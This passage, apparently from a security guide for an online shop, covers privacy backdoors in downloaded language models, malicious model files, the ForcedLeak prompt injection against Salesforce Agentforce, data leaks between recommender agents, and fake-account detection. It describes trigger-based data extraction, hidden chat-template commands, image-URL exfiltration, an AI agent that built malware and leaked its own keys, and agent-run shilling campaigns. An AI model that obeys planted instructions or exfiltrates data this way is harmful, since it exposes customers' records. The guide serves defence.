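Later work has weakened the second limit. In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the trap in the add-on. They studied federated training in which several companies, rather than customers' devices, fine-tune a shared model. A malicious server supplied the tampered add-on and used the changes sent back to recover between 53% and 80% of one company's 800 training texts, depending on the model and data. With AdamW, a common training method, many words came back slightly wrong ("Beyoncé" became "Beyoncy"), so a recovered name or phone number might be unreliable. The trap itself couldn't use LoRA's compressed format, but the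 rest of the model could. *MineGrad* (2026) reports recovering fine-tuning data by tampering with both the pretrained model and the LoRA add-on, so a shop shouldn't treat LoRA as a defence.

### Attacks that only need the finished model's answers

A supplier rarely gets the shop's fine-tuned weights back, but anyone can query a public assistant. In a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) tampered with models to make membership inference easier for an attacker who can only send queries. The attacker lists records that might be in the shop's data and trains the language model to memorise all of them before publishing it. Fine-tuning then reinforces the records that are in the shop's data, while the model starts to forget the rest. The attacker tells them apart by the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to each one.

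In the main test, the researchers planted personal details in the fine-tuning data of a small language model. Tampering raised the true-positive rate from 4.9% to 87.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker has 500 messages from an old leak, and 50 of them are also in the shop's training data. At these rates, tampering would let the attacker correctly flag about 44 of the 50, instead of two or three, while wrongly flagging four or five others.

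The test made memorisation easier by including each planted record ten times. The attacker also needed the model's probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show. But tampering didn't make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so an accuracy check wouldn't have caught it. LoRA reduced the true-positive rate to 32.6%, and a version of LoRA with heavily compressed weights reduced it to 4.9%, with some loss of quality. The true-positive rate was still 44.8% when the model showed only the five most probable words at each step.

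The attacker in this test had to know the records already, but *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack without that requirement. Before releasing a model, the attacker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating users' questions from its training data. After the shop fine-tunes the model on its customers' questions, the same instruction makes the model repeat them. In tests with 5,000 training examples, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew which words the questions began with.

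The attack works because some popular training software teaches a model to predict the customer's question as well as the reply. A shop can change the software's settings so that the model learns to predict only the replies. This should make the model much less likely to memorise questions, although staff replies can also contain names and order details.

Zhang and colleagues tested three defences:

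- Asking the model for its training data in different words sometimes revealed the tampering. One tampered model gave up 26.7% of the questions this way, compared with 4.6% for a clean one. When the attacker had used a nonsense phrase as the secret instruction, the figure was only 6.2%, too close to the clean model's to raise suspicion.
- Fine-tuning for longer generally made the leak worse, because the model memorised more of the shop's data.
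- Differential privacy nearly stopped the leak. It also cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%.

### Model code that looks for secrets

Some models need custom code to run, which their maker supplies along with the weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack hidden in such code. During fine-tuning, the code looks for text in the format of a secret, such as a password-like access key or an ID number, and adds training examples that teach the model to reveal each secret in response to a particular query. After the shop puts the model online, the attacker sends those queries. Each answer includes a check code that the attacker uses to tell real secrets from ones the model made up.

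The code attack works even if the training machine has no internet connection, because the secrets leave inside the finished model. In tests on code writing, medical questions and email summaries, it recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the planted secrets exactly, while the model's performance on its normal task fell by less than 3%. A weights-only attack like Zhang and colleagues' recovered none of these secrets, because random strings don't follow naturally from a familiar opening. The code attack's capacity is limited, though. When the researchers nearly doubled the share of secrets in the training text, the success rate for the same small model fell to 67% in one test.

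Four standard code scanners raised no alerts. Thirty audits by two AI models also missed the attack and described the code as unusual engineering. A filter on the assistant's replies blocked 77% of the stolen secrets when they appeared in plain text, but only 6% after the attacker encoded them. Differential privacy stopped the attack at $\varepsilon=4$, but it removed more than half of the model's gains from fine-tuning. Malicious code can also switch off differential privacy while running.

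| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs afterwards | What the tests recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | Weights | The fine-tuned weights | Dozens of records at most |
| Shi and colleagues | A trainable add-on | The changes made during training | 53–80% of one company's texts |
| Wen and colleagues | Weights | A list of possible records, and the model's probabilities | Membership only: 87.4% of targets in the main text test |
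| Zhang and colleagues | Weights | Many text replies | Up to 76.3% of questions |
| Li and colleagues | Model code | Text replies | 98.4–100% of planted secrets in the main tests |

The researchers built all of these tampered models themselves, so the results show what is possible but not how common such models are.

### Files that attack the machine

Hostile code in a model download can also steal whatever the training machine can reach, such as customer files, passwords and access to the order database. This is an ordinary break-in, and it can succeed before training starts.

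On 24 November 2026, the software security company JFrog documented a malicious upload to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama model, but the files contained a program that steals passwords and access keys instead of a model. The program ran when someone loaded the download with permission for custom code, before the computer read any weights.

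An AI agent had built the fake model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published its access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account posted another fake, which Hugging Face did not flag. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of any victim other than the agent.

Such attacks don't always need custom code. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in GGUF, a common format for running models on ordinary computers. They had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In two of them, the attacker had hidden a remote-control program for Windows at the end of the file. The file's chat template, a small script that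 prepares each prompt, made the model begin every reply with a command to unpack and run that program. The other three gave AI coding agents instructions to download and run a script. The number of downloads doesn't show how many computers were infected, because a person or an AI agent still had to run the command.

### The checks, in order

Malicious files have been found on public sites, and checking for them is quick. The shop should run those checks first and save the slower tests for models that pass.

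1. **Check the source and the checksum.** Follow the link from the maker's own website and record the exact version. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and even a small change to the file gives a different code. If the maker publishes one somewhere other than the download page, staff can use it to detect an altered copy. Impostors are common enough to make this worthwhile. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports mass fakes of the Qwen2 model on Hugging Face, including a popular one that contained no neural network at all. A checksum doesn't help if the maker is dishonest or someone has taken over the maker's account. The shop should also check every update as if it were a new model, because one of the malicious GGUF accounts added its trigger in a later update.

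2. **Use a safe file format.** Some older formats can run code as the computer opens them. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the weights without that ability, so it blocks code hidden in the weights file. It doesn't make the weights themselves trustworthy, and it has no effect on separate code files in the same download, which is where the fake Llama model kept its password stealer. GGUF files need a check of the chat template too.

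3. **Review the code, or avoid it.** The safest choice is a model that runs on a well-known library's built-in code, with permission for custom code switched off. This rules out many models, since Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face needed that permission. If the shop must use custom code, an engineer should trace everything it does with the training text and with the error that guides training. A clean scanner report isn't enough. Nor does code review find tampered weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a way to screen LoRA add-ons by their weights alone, but it targets backdoors that change a model's behaviour, such as hidden triggers in product titles, rather than those that capture data.

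4. **Train on an isolated machine.** The machine should have no network connection and no stored passwords. It should hold a one-off copy of the training data instead of a login to the customer database. Before making the copy, staff should remove card numbers, access keys and other details the model doesn't need, which also leaves less for Li and colleagues' attack to find. Isolation stops hostile code from sending data out during training. Allowing a connection only to Hugging Face would not be enough, because the fake Llama model sent stolen data through Hugging Face itself. Isolation doesn't stop secrets from leaving inside the weights. Custom code also gets its network access back if the shop later loads it on a live server.

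5. **Restrict who gets the weights.** The shop should not publish the fine-tuned model or send it to the supplier, an agency or a partner. This prevents an outsider from reading a data trap. A public assistant should return text without probabilities, which makes Wen and colleagues' attack harder. Limits on the number of requests may help against Zhang and colleagues' attack, which sampled 2,000 replies for each opening word it kept, or up to 100,000 replies for 50 words. They help less against Li and colleagues' attack, because its queries can ask for secrets one at a time.

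6. **Test for leaks before launch.** The shop can run the planted-secret test on the downloaded model and on a similar model from an unrelated maker, using the same training data. It should include invented phone numbers and access keys among the secrets, since malicious code may look for those formats. If 30 of 100 planted secrets come out of the first model and two come out of the second, the shop should reject the first, even if nobody can find the cause. A low score is weaker evidence, because the testers don't know the attacker's secret instruction. Staff can also compare the weights before and after training to look for parts that changed unusually. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring the changes in each layer, but they didn't test this as a defence.

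A model can pass all six checks and still contain a privacy backdoor that an attacker can exploit through queries. To protect the most sensitive messages, the shop would do better to leave them out of training or keep the finished model away from the public.

### Why loose differential privacy doesn't fix an untrusted model

These checks still matter when a shop trains with differential privacy under a loose privacy budget $\varepsilon$. The guarantee holds whatever weights the shop starts with, but a loose budget is safe in practice only while attacks reveal much less than the guarantee allows, and a tampered model closes most of that gap.

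Feng and Tramèr designed a model with a unit that responds only to a chosen target record. Differential privacy limits the change allowed at each training step, and the tampering concentrates nearly all of that change on a few weights whose positions the attacker knows. Over many steps, the changes add up enough to stand out from the noise, and the attacker can detect them by querying the finished model.

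Feng and Tramèr estimated the privacy loss for a small image model with most of its layers frozen. It came to between 64% and 73% of the theoretical maximum for budgets from 1 to 8. Because $\varepsilon$ is an exponent, the same percentage means very different things at the two ends of that range:

| Promised $\varepsilon$ | Estimated $\varepsilon$ under attack | How much more often the attack can flag a record that is in the training data than one that isn't |
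|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | About 2 times |
| 8 | 5.8 | About 300 times |

At $\varepsilon=1$, the shop still has real protection from a hostile supplier. At $\varepsilon=8$, the attack can identify the target's presence with high confidence.

Loose differential privacy settings stop some attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' test, even $\varepsilon=100$ reduced the average match between the model's output and the real questions from 50.9% to 1.3%. But the maker of a model can choose a different attack. If the shop relies on differential privacy with an untrusted model, it needs a strict privacy budget for each customer, enforced by training code that the model's maker didn't write and can't change.

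## Telling poisoning apart from direct access to customer databases

Poisoning an ordinary recommender does not give an attacker access to the customer database. Poisoning and database access are easy to confuse because some tampered models reveal their training records, and a hostile model file can steal any data on the training machine. A shop that confuses them may look for fake accounts while a thief is still using a stolen password.

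### Why a ranking model can't open the database

At the example shop, the nightly training job reads purchases from the database and produces a file of numbers. During the day, the shop's software uses that file to score each product and shows the customer the top ten. The model is only those numbers, so it has no database password and can't write a query or send anything over the internet. Poisoning changes the numbers, which may move the garlic press from 300th place to third, but the result is still a list of products.

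Someone with complete control of the model could in theory make it encode a phone number in a list of recommended products. An ordered list of ten products chosen from 1,000 can carry about 10 × log₂(1,000), or 100 bits, and a ten-digit phone number needs only about 33. But the model would need to have the number first, and the shop trains its recommender on purchases, not phone numbers. Fake ratings also give an attacker far less than complete control, though they can make recommendations give clues about a purchase, as the decoy attack does.

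Poisoning and theft can still occur together. An intruder who can write to the database can copy the customer table and also insert false ratings. If the shop finds both, one stolen administrator login may explain them, and the false ratings may have played no part in the theft.

### What changes when an agent can act

A language-model agent is different because the software around the model treats some of its output as commands. If the model writes a request to look up an order, the software runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt. If the model writes an email, the software may send it. Planted text that influences the model can therefore make the agent take actions with whatever permissions the shop gave it.

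The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Willison thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, and that the way to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. Willison rejects filters that catch 99% of attacks, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

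Here is how the combination might look for four systems at the shop:

| System | Records it can look up | Ways out for the data | What planted text could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly recommender | None | A list of products | Nothing from the database |
| Assistant that reads only product pages | None | Replies, links and images | Whatever the customer typed in the chat |
| Assistant that can see the logged-in customer's orders | One customer's | Replies, links and images | That customer's orders |
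| Staff agent for marketing | Everyone's | Emails, links and images | Any customer's record |

The third row applies only if the order look-up takes the customer's identity from the login. If the model supplies the customer number instead, planted text might cause it to supply another customer's, and the assistant belongs in the fourth row.

### ForcedLeak, step by step

The best-documented example in marketing software is ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with its customer-management system. Noma Security named the flaw and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). It scored 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns forms submitted on a public website into records of possible customers, or "leads".

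The data moved like this:

1. The attacker filled in the public form and hid instructions in its Description field. This field has room for about 42,000 characters, as ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) points out, so a long set of instructions fitted easily.
2. Salesforce stored the form as an ordinary lead. Nothing happened yet.
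3. An employee later asked Agentforce about the lead. Information Security Buzz identifies this ordinary query as the moment the agent read the hidden text.
4. The agent treated the text as instructions, collected other customer data and put it into the web address of an image.
5. Requesting the image sent the address, and the customer data inside it, to the server that hosted the image.

A security rule limiting which sites Agentforce pages could contact should have stopped step 5. But the list of permitted sites still included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. According to Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk*, the researchers bought that domain for about $5, which gave them control of a permitted site.

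The attacker did not need a Salesforce login, because the employee had one and the agent used its existing access. An investigator who checked only for suspicious logins would find nothing wrong. Noma's work was a demonstration, and the news reports describe what thieves could have taken, not an actual theft.

Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and by 8 September was enforcing a list of trusted addresses. In a statement quoted by the news site Salesforce Ben, a spokesperson described patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The fix removes the sending route in step 5, but it doesn't by itself stop an agent from obeying text in a lead. A company that lets its agent email outsiders would therefore need to check the email route separately.

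### Why this was prompt injection

ForcedLeak was an indirect prompt injection, because the hidden text affected the model only through the prompt and changed no training data or weights. The text was stored in a database before it reached the prompt, which may be why people call such attacks poisoning, but a database record is training data only if a model is trained on it.

The hidden text could later poison the model if the company fine-tunes its agent on old leads, or on transcripts of the agent's past conversations with staff, because the text would then be in the training set. Transcripts would be worse than leads because they would also contain the agent's reply following the hidden instructions, so the model would be trained on an example of the attack working. If the reply included other customers' details, those would enter the training data too.

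A single form submission would probably have little effect on the model's weights, since the *SilentCall* attack needed at least 750 poisoned examples, but a public form can accept that many unless something limits submissions. A poisoned agent would still need access to records and a way to send them out, so removing its means of sending data helps against both attacks. To tell the two attacks apart, an investigator can replay the request without the planted text or saved memories, as with a suspicious recommendation.

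### Leaks between recommender agents

Agents may also give away data by talking to one another. Hu, Xie and colleagues at Amazon and the University of Oxford studied this in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026), presented at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. In the design they tested, every customer and every product has its own language-model agent, which keeps notes in plain text. When a customer's agent talks to a product's agent, both sets of notes can change.

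The researchers simulated 100 users from MovieLens with 50, 100 or 200 films. In the main experiments, the attacker controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the film agents, either by rewriting their instructions or by planting text in their profiles. To measure leaks, the researchers put 13 invented personal details into the memories of user agents. The details covered identity, contact, location, times and dates, and regulated data. Attacking agents then tried to extract them over 50 turns of conversation. The leak rate was the share of planted details they recovered.

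Leaks grew quickly at first and then levelled off. A user agent that dealt with two or three films per turn leaked considerably more than one that dealt with a single film, although the rates for two and three ended up almost the same. The number of films in the catalogue made hardly any difference. The paper shows the leak rates only as curves, so it gives no single percentage to compare with other attacks.

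It does give percentages for a separate test, which measured how far planted text spread rather than how often personal details leaked. With 100 films and two films per turn, a program that detects and isolates suspicious agents cut the share of honest user agents carrying the text from 32.2% to 5.9%, but the share of film agents only from 62.5% to 47.4%. The researchers tried four defences, but none against the theft of personal details.

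The study supports the general point that private notes are at risk when an agent discusses them with strangers' agents. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a real shop. The researchers planted the details where the agents could read them, used one small dataset, and left significance testing across repeated runs for future work. Another language model judged most of the results.

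The study also covered a second design, in which a central coordinator passes on all messages. The leak attacks wouldn't work there without major changes, because the agents never exchange messages directly. This doesn't prove the design is safe, since nobody in the study built an attack for it. A simpler precaution for a shop considering such a system is to keep phone numbers and addresses out of the agents' notes, since an agent doesn't need them to recommend films or cookware.

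The attack works through text that agents read while they run, as in ForcedLeak. The attacker corrupts the agents' instructions and memory, as in assistant memory poisoning, without retraining any model.

### How thieves have taken marketing data

Bazaarvoice runs product reviews for thousands of online shops. Intruders got into its systems in October 2026, between 15 and 22 October according to the German drugstore chain dm (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers grab dm shoppers' personal data through Bazaarvoice breach*). They took the first names, email addresses, order numbers and order values of dm customers in Germany. For customers of Noel Leeming, an electronics chain in New Zealand, the stolen data also included partial IP addresses, which can indicate a city or region.

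HEMA, a Dutch department store, told customers that the intruders had breached one of Bazaarvoice's servers (Fadda, *Il data breach che non sai di avere*, 2026). The data covered people who ordered online between 10 September and 22 October. A HEMA spokeswoman put their number at about 500,000 (Dagblad010, *Gegevens van circa 500.000 HEMA-klanten gelekt na hack*, 2026). The breach also affected about 26,000 customers of JBC, a Belgian clothing chain (Gondola, *Ook JBC slachtoffer van datalek bij Bazaarvoice*). The three chains named first did not lose passwords or payment details.

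The evidence points to copied customer records rather than poisoning, although Bazaarvoice handles reviews and is therefore an obvious target for fake ones. Customers could be affected without having written a review, because Bazaarvoice also held their order details so it could email them to request one. The stolen fields are what a mailing list for those requests would contain. The HEMA orders go back five weeks before the intrusion, which suggests that the thieves copied stored records instead of watching new ones arrive. The scale also fits a copied file much better than extraction from a model.

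At the start of December, it was still not public whether the intruders had reached the server through a stolen password, a software flaw or something else. Tweakers' *Gegevens klanten HEMA en Hornbach zijn gelekt door hack server toeleverancier* reports that HEMA had asked Bazaarvoice for an explanation. Nothing in the accounts published so far suggests that false training data played a part.

The cause of the Salesloft Drift theft is better known. Drift is a chat tool for company websites, and many companies had connected it to their Salesforce accounts. These connections use access tokens, which let one program read another's data without a password. In August 2025 thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Salesloft, which owns Drift, later found that intruders had entered its GitHub account, where it kept program code, and then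 Drift's cloud systems, where they obtained the tokens.

In the Drift theft, the thieves queried Salesforce themselves. They didn't have to manipulate a model, and cancelling the tokens ended their access. The theft is easy to confuse with ForcedLeak because both involved an AI chat product and Salesforce data in the summer of 2025.

Three smaller incidents in 2026 followed a similar pattern. UpGuard's *Optimizely Data Breach* (2026) describes an attack on a company that sells website testing and personalisation software. Nickey Kehoe's *Notice of Data Security Incident* is the retailer's letter about customer data in Klaviyo, its email marketing service. Arghire's *BigCommerce Data Stolen via Ribon Apps Hack* (2026) covers a theft through add-ons for online shops.

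| Incident | What the thieves took | Reported way in |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Data from connected Salesforce accounts | Stolen access tokens |
| Optimizely, February 2026 | Basic business contact details | A deceptive phone call |
| Nickey Kehoe's Klaviyo account, March 2026 | Customer information | Compromised login details |
| Ribon's BigCommerce apps, reported in September 2026 | Customer data | A compromised application key, then scripts placed in shops' pages |
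| Bazaarvoice, October 2026 | Names, email addresses and order details | A breached server; how the intruders reached it is not public |

In the BigCommerce case, the thieves injected program code into web pages. A browser ran the code and no language model had to read it, so this was not prompt injection, although both are called "injection".

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of poisoning that exposed customer records. But they are a handful of publicised incidents, not the result of a systematic search of breach registers, court files and company reports, so they can't establish that such a case has never happened. The few real poisoning cases that NIST lists concern how systems behaved, not stolen customer records.

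Public reports might also miss a poisoning attack. Exports made with a stolen token appear in a log, but a model may leak a record in an answer that looks like any other. Few companies would notice, and if a partner inferred a customer's purchase from recommendations, the customer might never learn how. Still, a shop planning its next week of security work can consider five real thefts that, as far as the published evidence shows, didn't require tampering with a model's training data.

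### Classifying an incident from its evidence

The team should work on copies and save the logs before it deletes anything. An incident can end up with more than one label.

1. **Identify what got out.** List the exact fields, the number of customers and the range of dates, then find every system that held that combination. If a file for sale contains 30,000 email addresses with order numbers, the shop's recommender can't be the source, because it never had them. If nothing got out and only the rankings changed, skip to step 5.
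2. **Look for direct access.** Check logins, database queries, exports, access tokens and backups, at the shop and at each supplier that held the data. An unexplained export of the same records is strong evidence of an ordinary break-in. A clean log is weak evidence against one if the log covers only part of the period.
3. **Check whether an agent fetched the records.** If it did, recover the full prompt and look for text from outsiders. Repeat the request with and without that text. If the agent sends data out only when the text is present, this is prompt injection. If the text came from a saved note, add memory poisoning.
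4. **Test the model without access to records.** Disconnect its look-up tools, empty its memory and remove customer data from the prompt. If it still produces real details, they probably came from its training data. Then retrain several times without the suspicious records. A leak that disappears, when removing the same number of ordinary records makes no difference, points to data poisoning. If the leak remains, repeat the training with a different pretrained model, since the original may contain a privacy backdoor. A leak that survives both changes may simply mean that the model memorises too much.
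5. **Test changed rankings separately.** Retrain without the suspected fake accounts. If the garlic press drops back to its old place, the shop has found poisoning that changed what customers saw.
6. **Leave the cause open if the evidence runs out.** "Customer records exposed, cause unknown" is a better entry than a guess. The shop can still cancel suspect logins and tokens, switch off the agent's sending routes and begin any breach notification while it investigates.

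## Preventing, detecting and responding to poisoning

If fake accounts have pushed the garlic press into thousands of customers' lists, the shop has to undo that attack and make the next one harder. Wang and colleagues divide defences for recommenders into filtering out poisoned data before training and training in a way that tolerates any that gets through. The shop also needs to limit who can write to the data, and to be able to roll back when a defence fails.

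### Controls in the order to adopt them

The first three controls need no machine learning, and they also make the later ones work better.

1. Raise the cost of accounts and interactions. The recommender should learn from paid orders, and only after the return period has ended, so that a seller can't buy goods, influence the model and then get a refund. A click can still change what that customer sees during the same visit, as long as it doesn't enter the training data that affects everyone else.

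2. Record where each training record came from. For every order, rating and edit to a product page, the shop should store the account, the time, the entry point and the training runs that used it. Otherwise staff may identify a fake account and still not know which models learned from it. The same log should cover the pretrained models the shop downloads.

3. Cap the influence of any account, and of new accounts as a group.

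4. Screen for coordinated behaviour.

5. Train the model so that a few false records can't move it far.

6. Release new models in stages. The shop can compute every customer's list before a model goes live and compare it with the previous night's. In the earlier test on a copy of the shop, between 380 and 520 customers normally saw the press, and 1,000 optimised fakes raised that to about 9,000. Staff should hold back a model that moves any product that far without an obvious reason, such as a sale. A model that passes can go to 1% of customers for a day.

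7. Keep clean snapshots, which are dated copies of the training data, model and code. The training job's own login shouldn't be able to change them. Nightly copies for a month and monthly copies for a year would let the shop go back past a slow attack. "Clean" only means that nobody has found poison in a copy yet. Snapshots contain customer records, so the shop must reapply later deletion requests whenever it restores one.

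Snapshots are last because they don't prevent anything, but nobody can make one retroactively. The shop should start saving them on the first day.

The third control is easy to get wrong. Suppose the press has six genuine ratings that average 2.5 stars, and 100 fake accounts each give it five. The average rises to 4.86. A limit of one rating per account changes nothing, because each fake account rates the press only once. If accounts less than six months old can instead supply at most 20% of the total weight in a product's average, the 100 fakes count as 1.5 ratings, and the average is (6 × 2.5 + 1.5 × 5) / 7.5, or 3.0.

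An attacker can get around this rule by opening accounts and waiting six months. The rule also hurts new products that only new customers have bought, so the shop would need to count each such product's first few ratings at full weight.

### How detectors find fake accounts

Most detectors work before training, according to Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*. They turn each account's behaviour into a few numbers and look for unusual values. One widely used number is the rating deviation from mean agreement:

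$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{|R_i|}$$

Here $I_u$ is the set of products the account has rated, $r_{ui}$ is its rating of product $i$, $\bar r_i$ is that product's average rating and $|R_i|$ is the number of ratings it has. The score is high for accounts whose ratings are far from the average on products that few people have rated.

Suppose one fake account gives the press five stars and rates 20 best-sellers within 0.2 stars of their averages. Each best-seller has 2,000 ratings. If the detector uses the press's six genuine ratings, the account scores about 0.02. A real customer who rated 21 best-sellers one star above or below their averages scores 0.0005, about 40 times less.

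If 100 fake accounts rate the press and the detector includes their ratings in the average, each account's rating nearly matches the other 99, and its score falls to about 0.00016. This is lower than the real customer's score, so the larger attack is harder to detect. The shop can avoid this by taking the average and the number of ratings from an older snapshot.

Another common detection feature is an account's average similarity to its nearest neighbours. Fake accounts typically score lower than real customers, but fakes that copy one another can score unusually high. The shop should therefore check for both very low and very high scores.

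A program can learn from labelled examples which combinations of features indicate a fake account, but the examples usually come from simulated attacks, and real customers greatly outnumber fakes. Clustering needs no labels because it groups similar accounts and looks for groups whose members are suspiciously alike, though it may miss fakes that resemble genuine customers. Semi-supervised methods start with a few labelled accounts and use the unlabelled ones to refine their estimates.

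**Principal component analysis**

This technique summarises a large table by the few patterns that explain most of its variation. Bhaskar Mehta and co-workers applied it to fake profiles in 2007. The method puts each user's ratings on a common scale, measures how each pair of users' ratings vary together, and extracts the main patterns. With three patterns, an account's score is

$$s_u=\sum_{j=1}^{3}v_{ju}^2$$

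where $v_{ju}$ is the account's weight in pattern $j$. The accounts with the lowest scores are the suspects. Real customers share tastes, such as a liking for baking equipment, so their ratings tend to rise and fall together. A fake whose filler ratings are random values near each product's average doesn't follow any of those tastes.

The method ranks accounts without determining how many are fake, so staff have to choose a cut-off. Attackers can also make their profiles much harder for this method to find by choosing fillers from the most popular products, as Neil Hurley and co-workers showed in 2009.

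**Graphs and sequences**

A graph method treats customers and products as points and each purchase as a line between them. If 100 accounts all bought the press and the same 20 other products, each purchase might look ordinary, but the dense block of lines between those accounts and products would look unusual. GraphRfi, a method in Zhang and colleagues' survey, runs during training. It assumes that real people are fairly predictable, and treats a large gap between an account's predicted and actual behaviour as a sign of fraud.

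Sequence models also use the order of events. Someone furnishing a kitchen might buy a pan, then a lid, then a replacement handle, whereas software filling a fake profile may buy them in any order. LoRec, another method in the survey, combines a sequence model with the recommender's own lists of numbers. It also uses a language model's general knowledge to recognise attacks that weren't in its training examples.

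**Language-model screening**

Ratings alone don't show whether a set of products makes sense together. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that also reads product titles and descriptions. Behavioural checks that need little computation pick out suspicious users, then a small language model judges whether each user's choices are consistent. The researchers trained that model further by rewarding good judgements. They report that the detector was effective against six kinds of attack and also worked on attacks it hadn't seen.

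Checking only the suspicious accounts keeps the cost down, which matters with 200,000 customers. But a real household that buys a bath mat, a pasta pot and a bicycle pump in one week can also look incoherent, and an attacker can use a language model to write a believable shopping history. Sellers also write some of the text that the auditor processes, and a hidden instruction in a product description could cause the auditor to classify a fake account as genuine. The shop should therefore test the auditor for prompt injection.

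### When the attacker knows the detector

SemanticShield's test on unseen attack methods shows that the detector can generalise, but those methods weren't designed to defeat it. A serious attacker would adapt, trying different profiles until they got past the detector.

Earlier results suggest that making an attack stealthier also makes it less effective. When Hidano and colleagues made the fake accounts in their decoy attack harder to detect, the attack identified fewer people. Mao and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their attack through a bridge product. With ten fake accounts, the attack worked best when every fake account included both products, but this also made it easier to catch with a simple test for products that appear together too often.

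Small attacks are hard to detect even when attackers make little effort to hide them. In one of Mao and colleagues' tests, the detection AUC for an older attack was 0.55, barely better than guessing. That test used five fake accounts, so the figure is imprecise.

Newer attacks are designed to be both effective and inconspicuous. Qiao, Chen and Yuan (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generate fake users with a diffusion model, which refines random noise in steps, as image generators do. The attacker can control how strongly each profile promotes the target. An extra term in training spreads the profiles out, which should make them harder to detect by clustering.

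*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack in which AI agents run a campaign of fake profiles to promote a product. A coordinator directs a group of worker agents that switch roles during the campaign. With the same number of fake profiles as existing attacks, this attack promoted its targets more strongly, did less damage to other recommendations and made representative detectors less effective. The researchers conclude that defences may have to handle campaigns that adapt, as well as individual fake profiles.

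These results make it unwise to rely on a detector's published score, but a detector can still make an attack more expensive, for example by forcing a seller to buy 20 plausible products per account. To measure this, the shop can give a test team the detector's scores for two weeks and ask it to promote a product on a copy of the system. The shop can then estimate how many customers would see the product and what the campaign would have cost.

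### Why most flagged customers are real

Suppose 100 of the shop's 200,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 1% of real customers. It would flag 90 fake accounts and about 2,000 real ones (1% of 199,900), so only 4.3% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

| Accounts that remain | Fake | Real | Share that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 199,900 | 0.05% |
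| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 1,999 | 4.3% |
| Flagged, and failed a second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Flagged, and rated the press | 90 | At most 6 | At least 94% |

For half of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 2,200 real customers. Few tests include enough real customers to measure a rate that low.

The third row adds a check that catches 90% of the fakes it sees and wrongly fails 5% of real customers. It assumes the two checks make mistakes about different people. If both tend to flag customers with unusual tastes, far more than 100 real people will still be wrongly flagged.

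The last row is more useful because the attacker can't easily avoid the pattern it relies on. In a direct promotion attack, most of the fakes have to rate the target, whereas wrongly flagged customers are scattered across the catalogue. The press had only six genuine ratings, so even if the detector flags all six customers, 90 of the 96 flagged raters are fake. Staff can find the target without knowing it in advance by listing the share of each product's recent raters who are flagged. The press will stand out at 85% or more, compared with an overall rate of about 1%.

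This works less well for a best-seller. If the target has 6,000 genuine ratings, about 60 of the flagged raters will be genuine, and flagged accounts will make up only about 2.5% of its raters.

### What to do with a flagged account

Zhang and colleagues advise designers of future detectors to keep precision high while trying to catch more fakes, because wrongly flagging real users harms them and the business. The shop can reduce that harm by leaving flagged accounts open and keeping their data out of the recommender. At the rates above, this removes about 1% of real customers from training, which should barely affect recommendations. Suspending the same people could cost $120,000 a year if each spends $60.

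Silently ignoring an attacker's accounts also gives away less information than disabling them. If the accounts stop working, the seller learns which ones the shop caught. Otherwise, the seller may keep paying for accounts that the shop ignores.

A gentler version reduces an account's weight instead of excluding it. GraphRfi and LoRec do this during training, in essence by minimising

$$\sum_u P(u\text{ is genuine})\,L_u$$

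where $L_u$ is the model's error on account $u$'s data. Ninety fakes with a 10% estimated chance of being genuine then count as nine accounts. A real customer with an 80% estimate keeps most of their influence.

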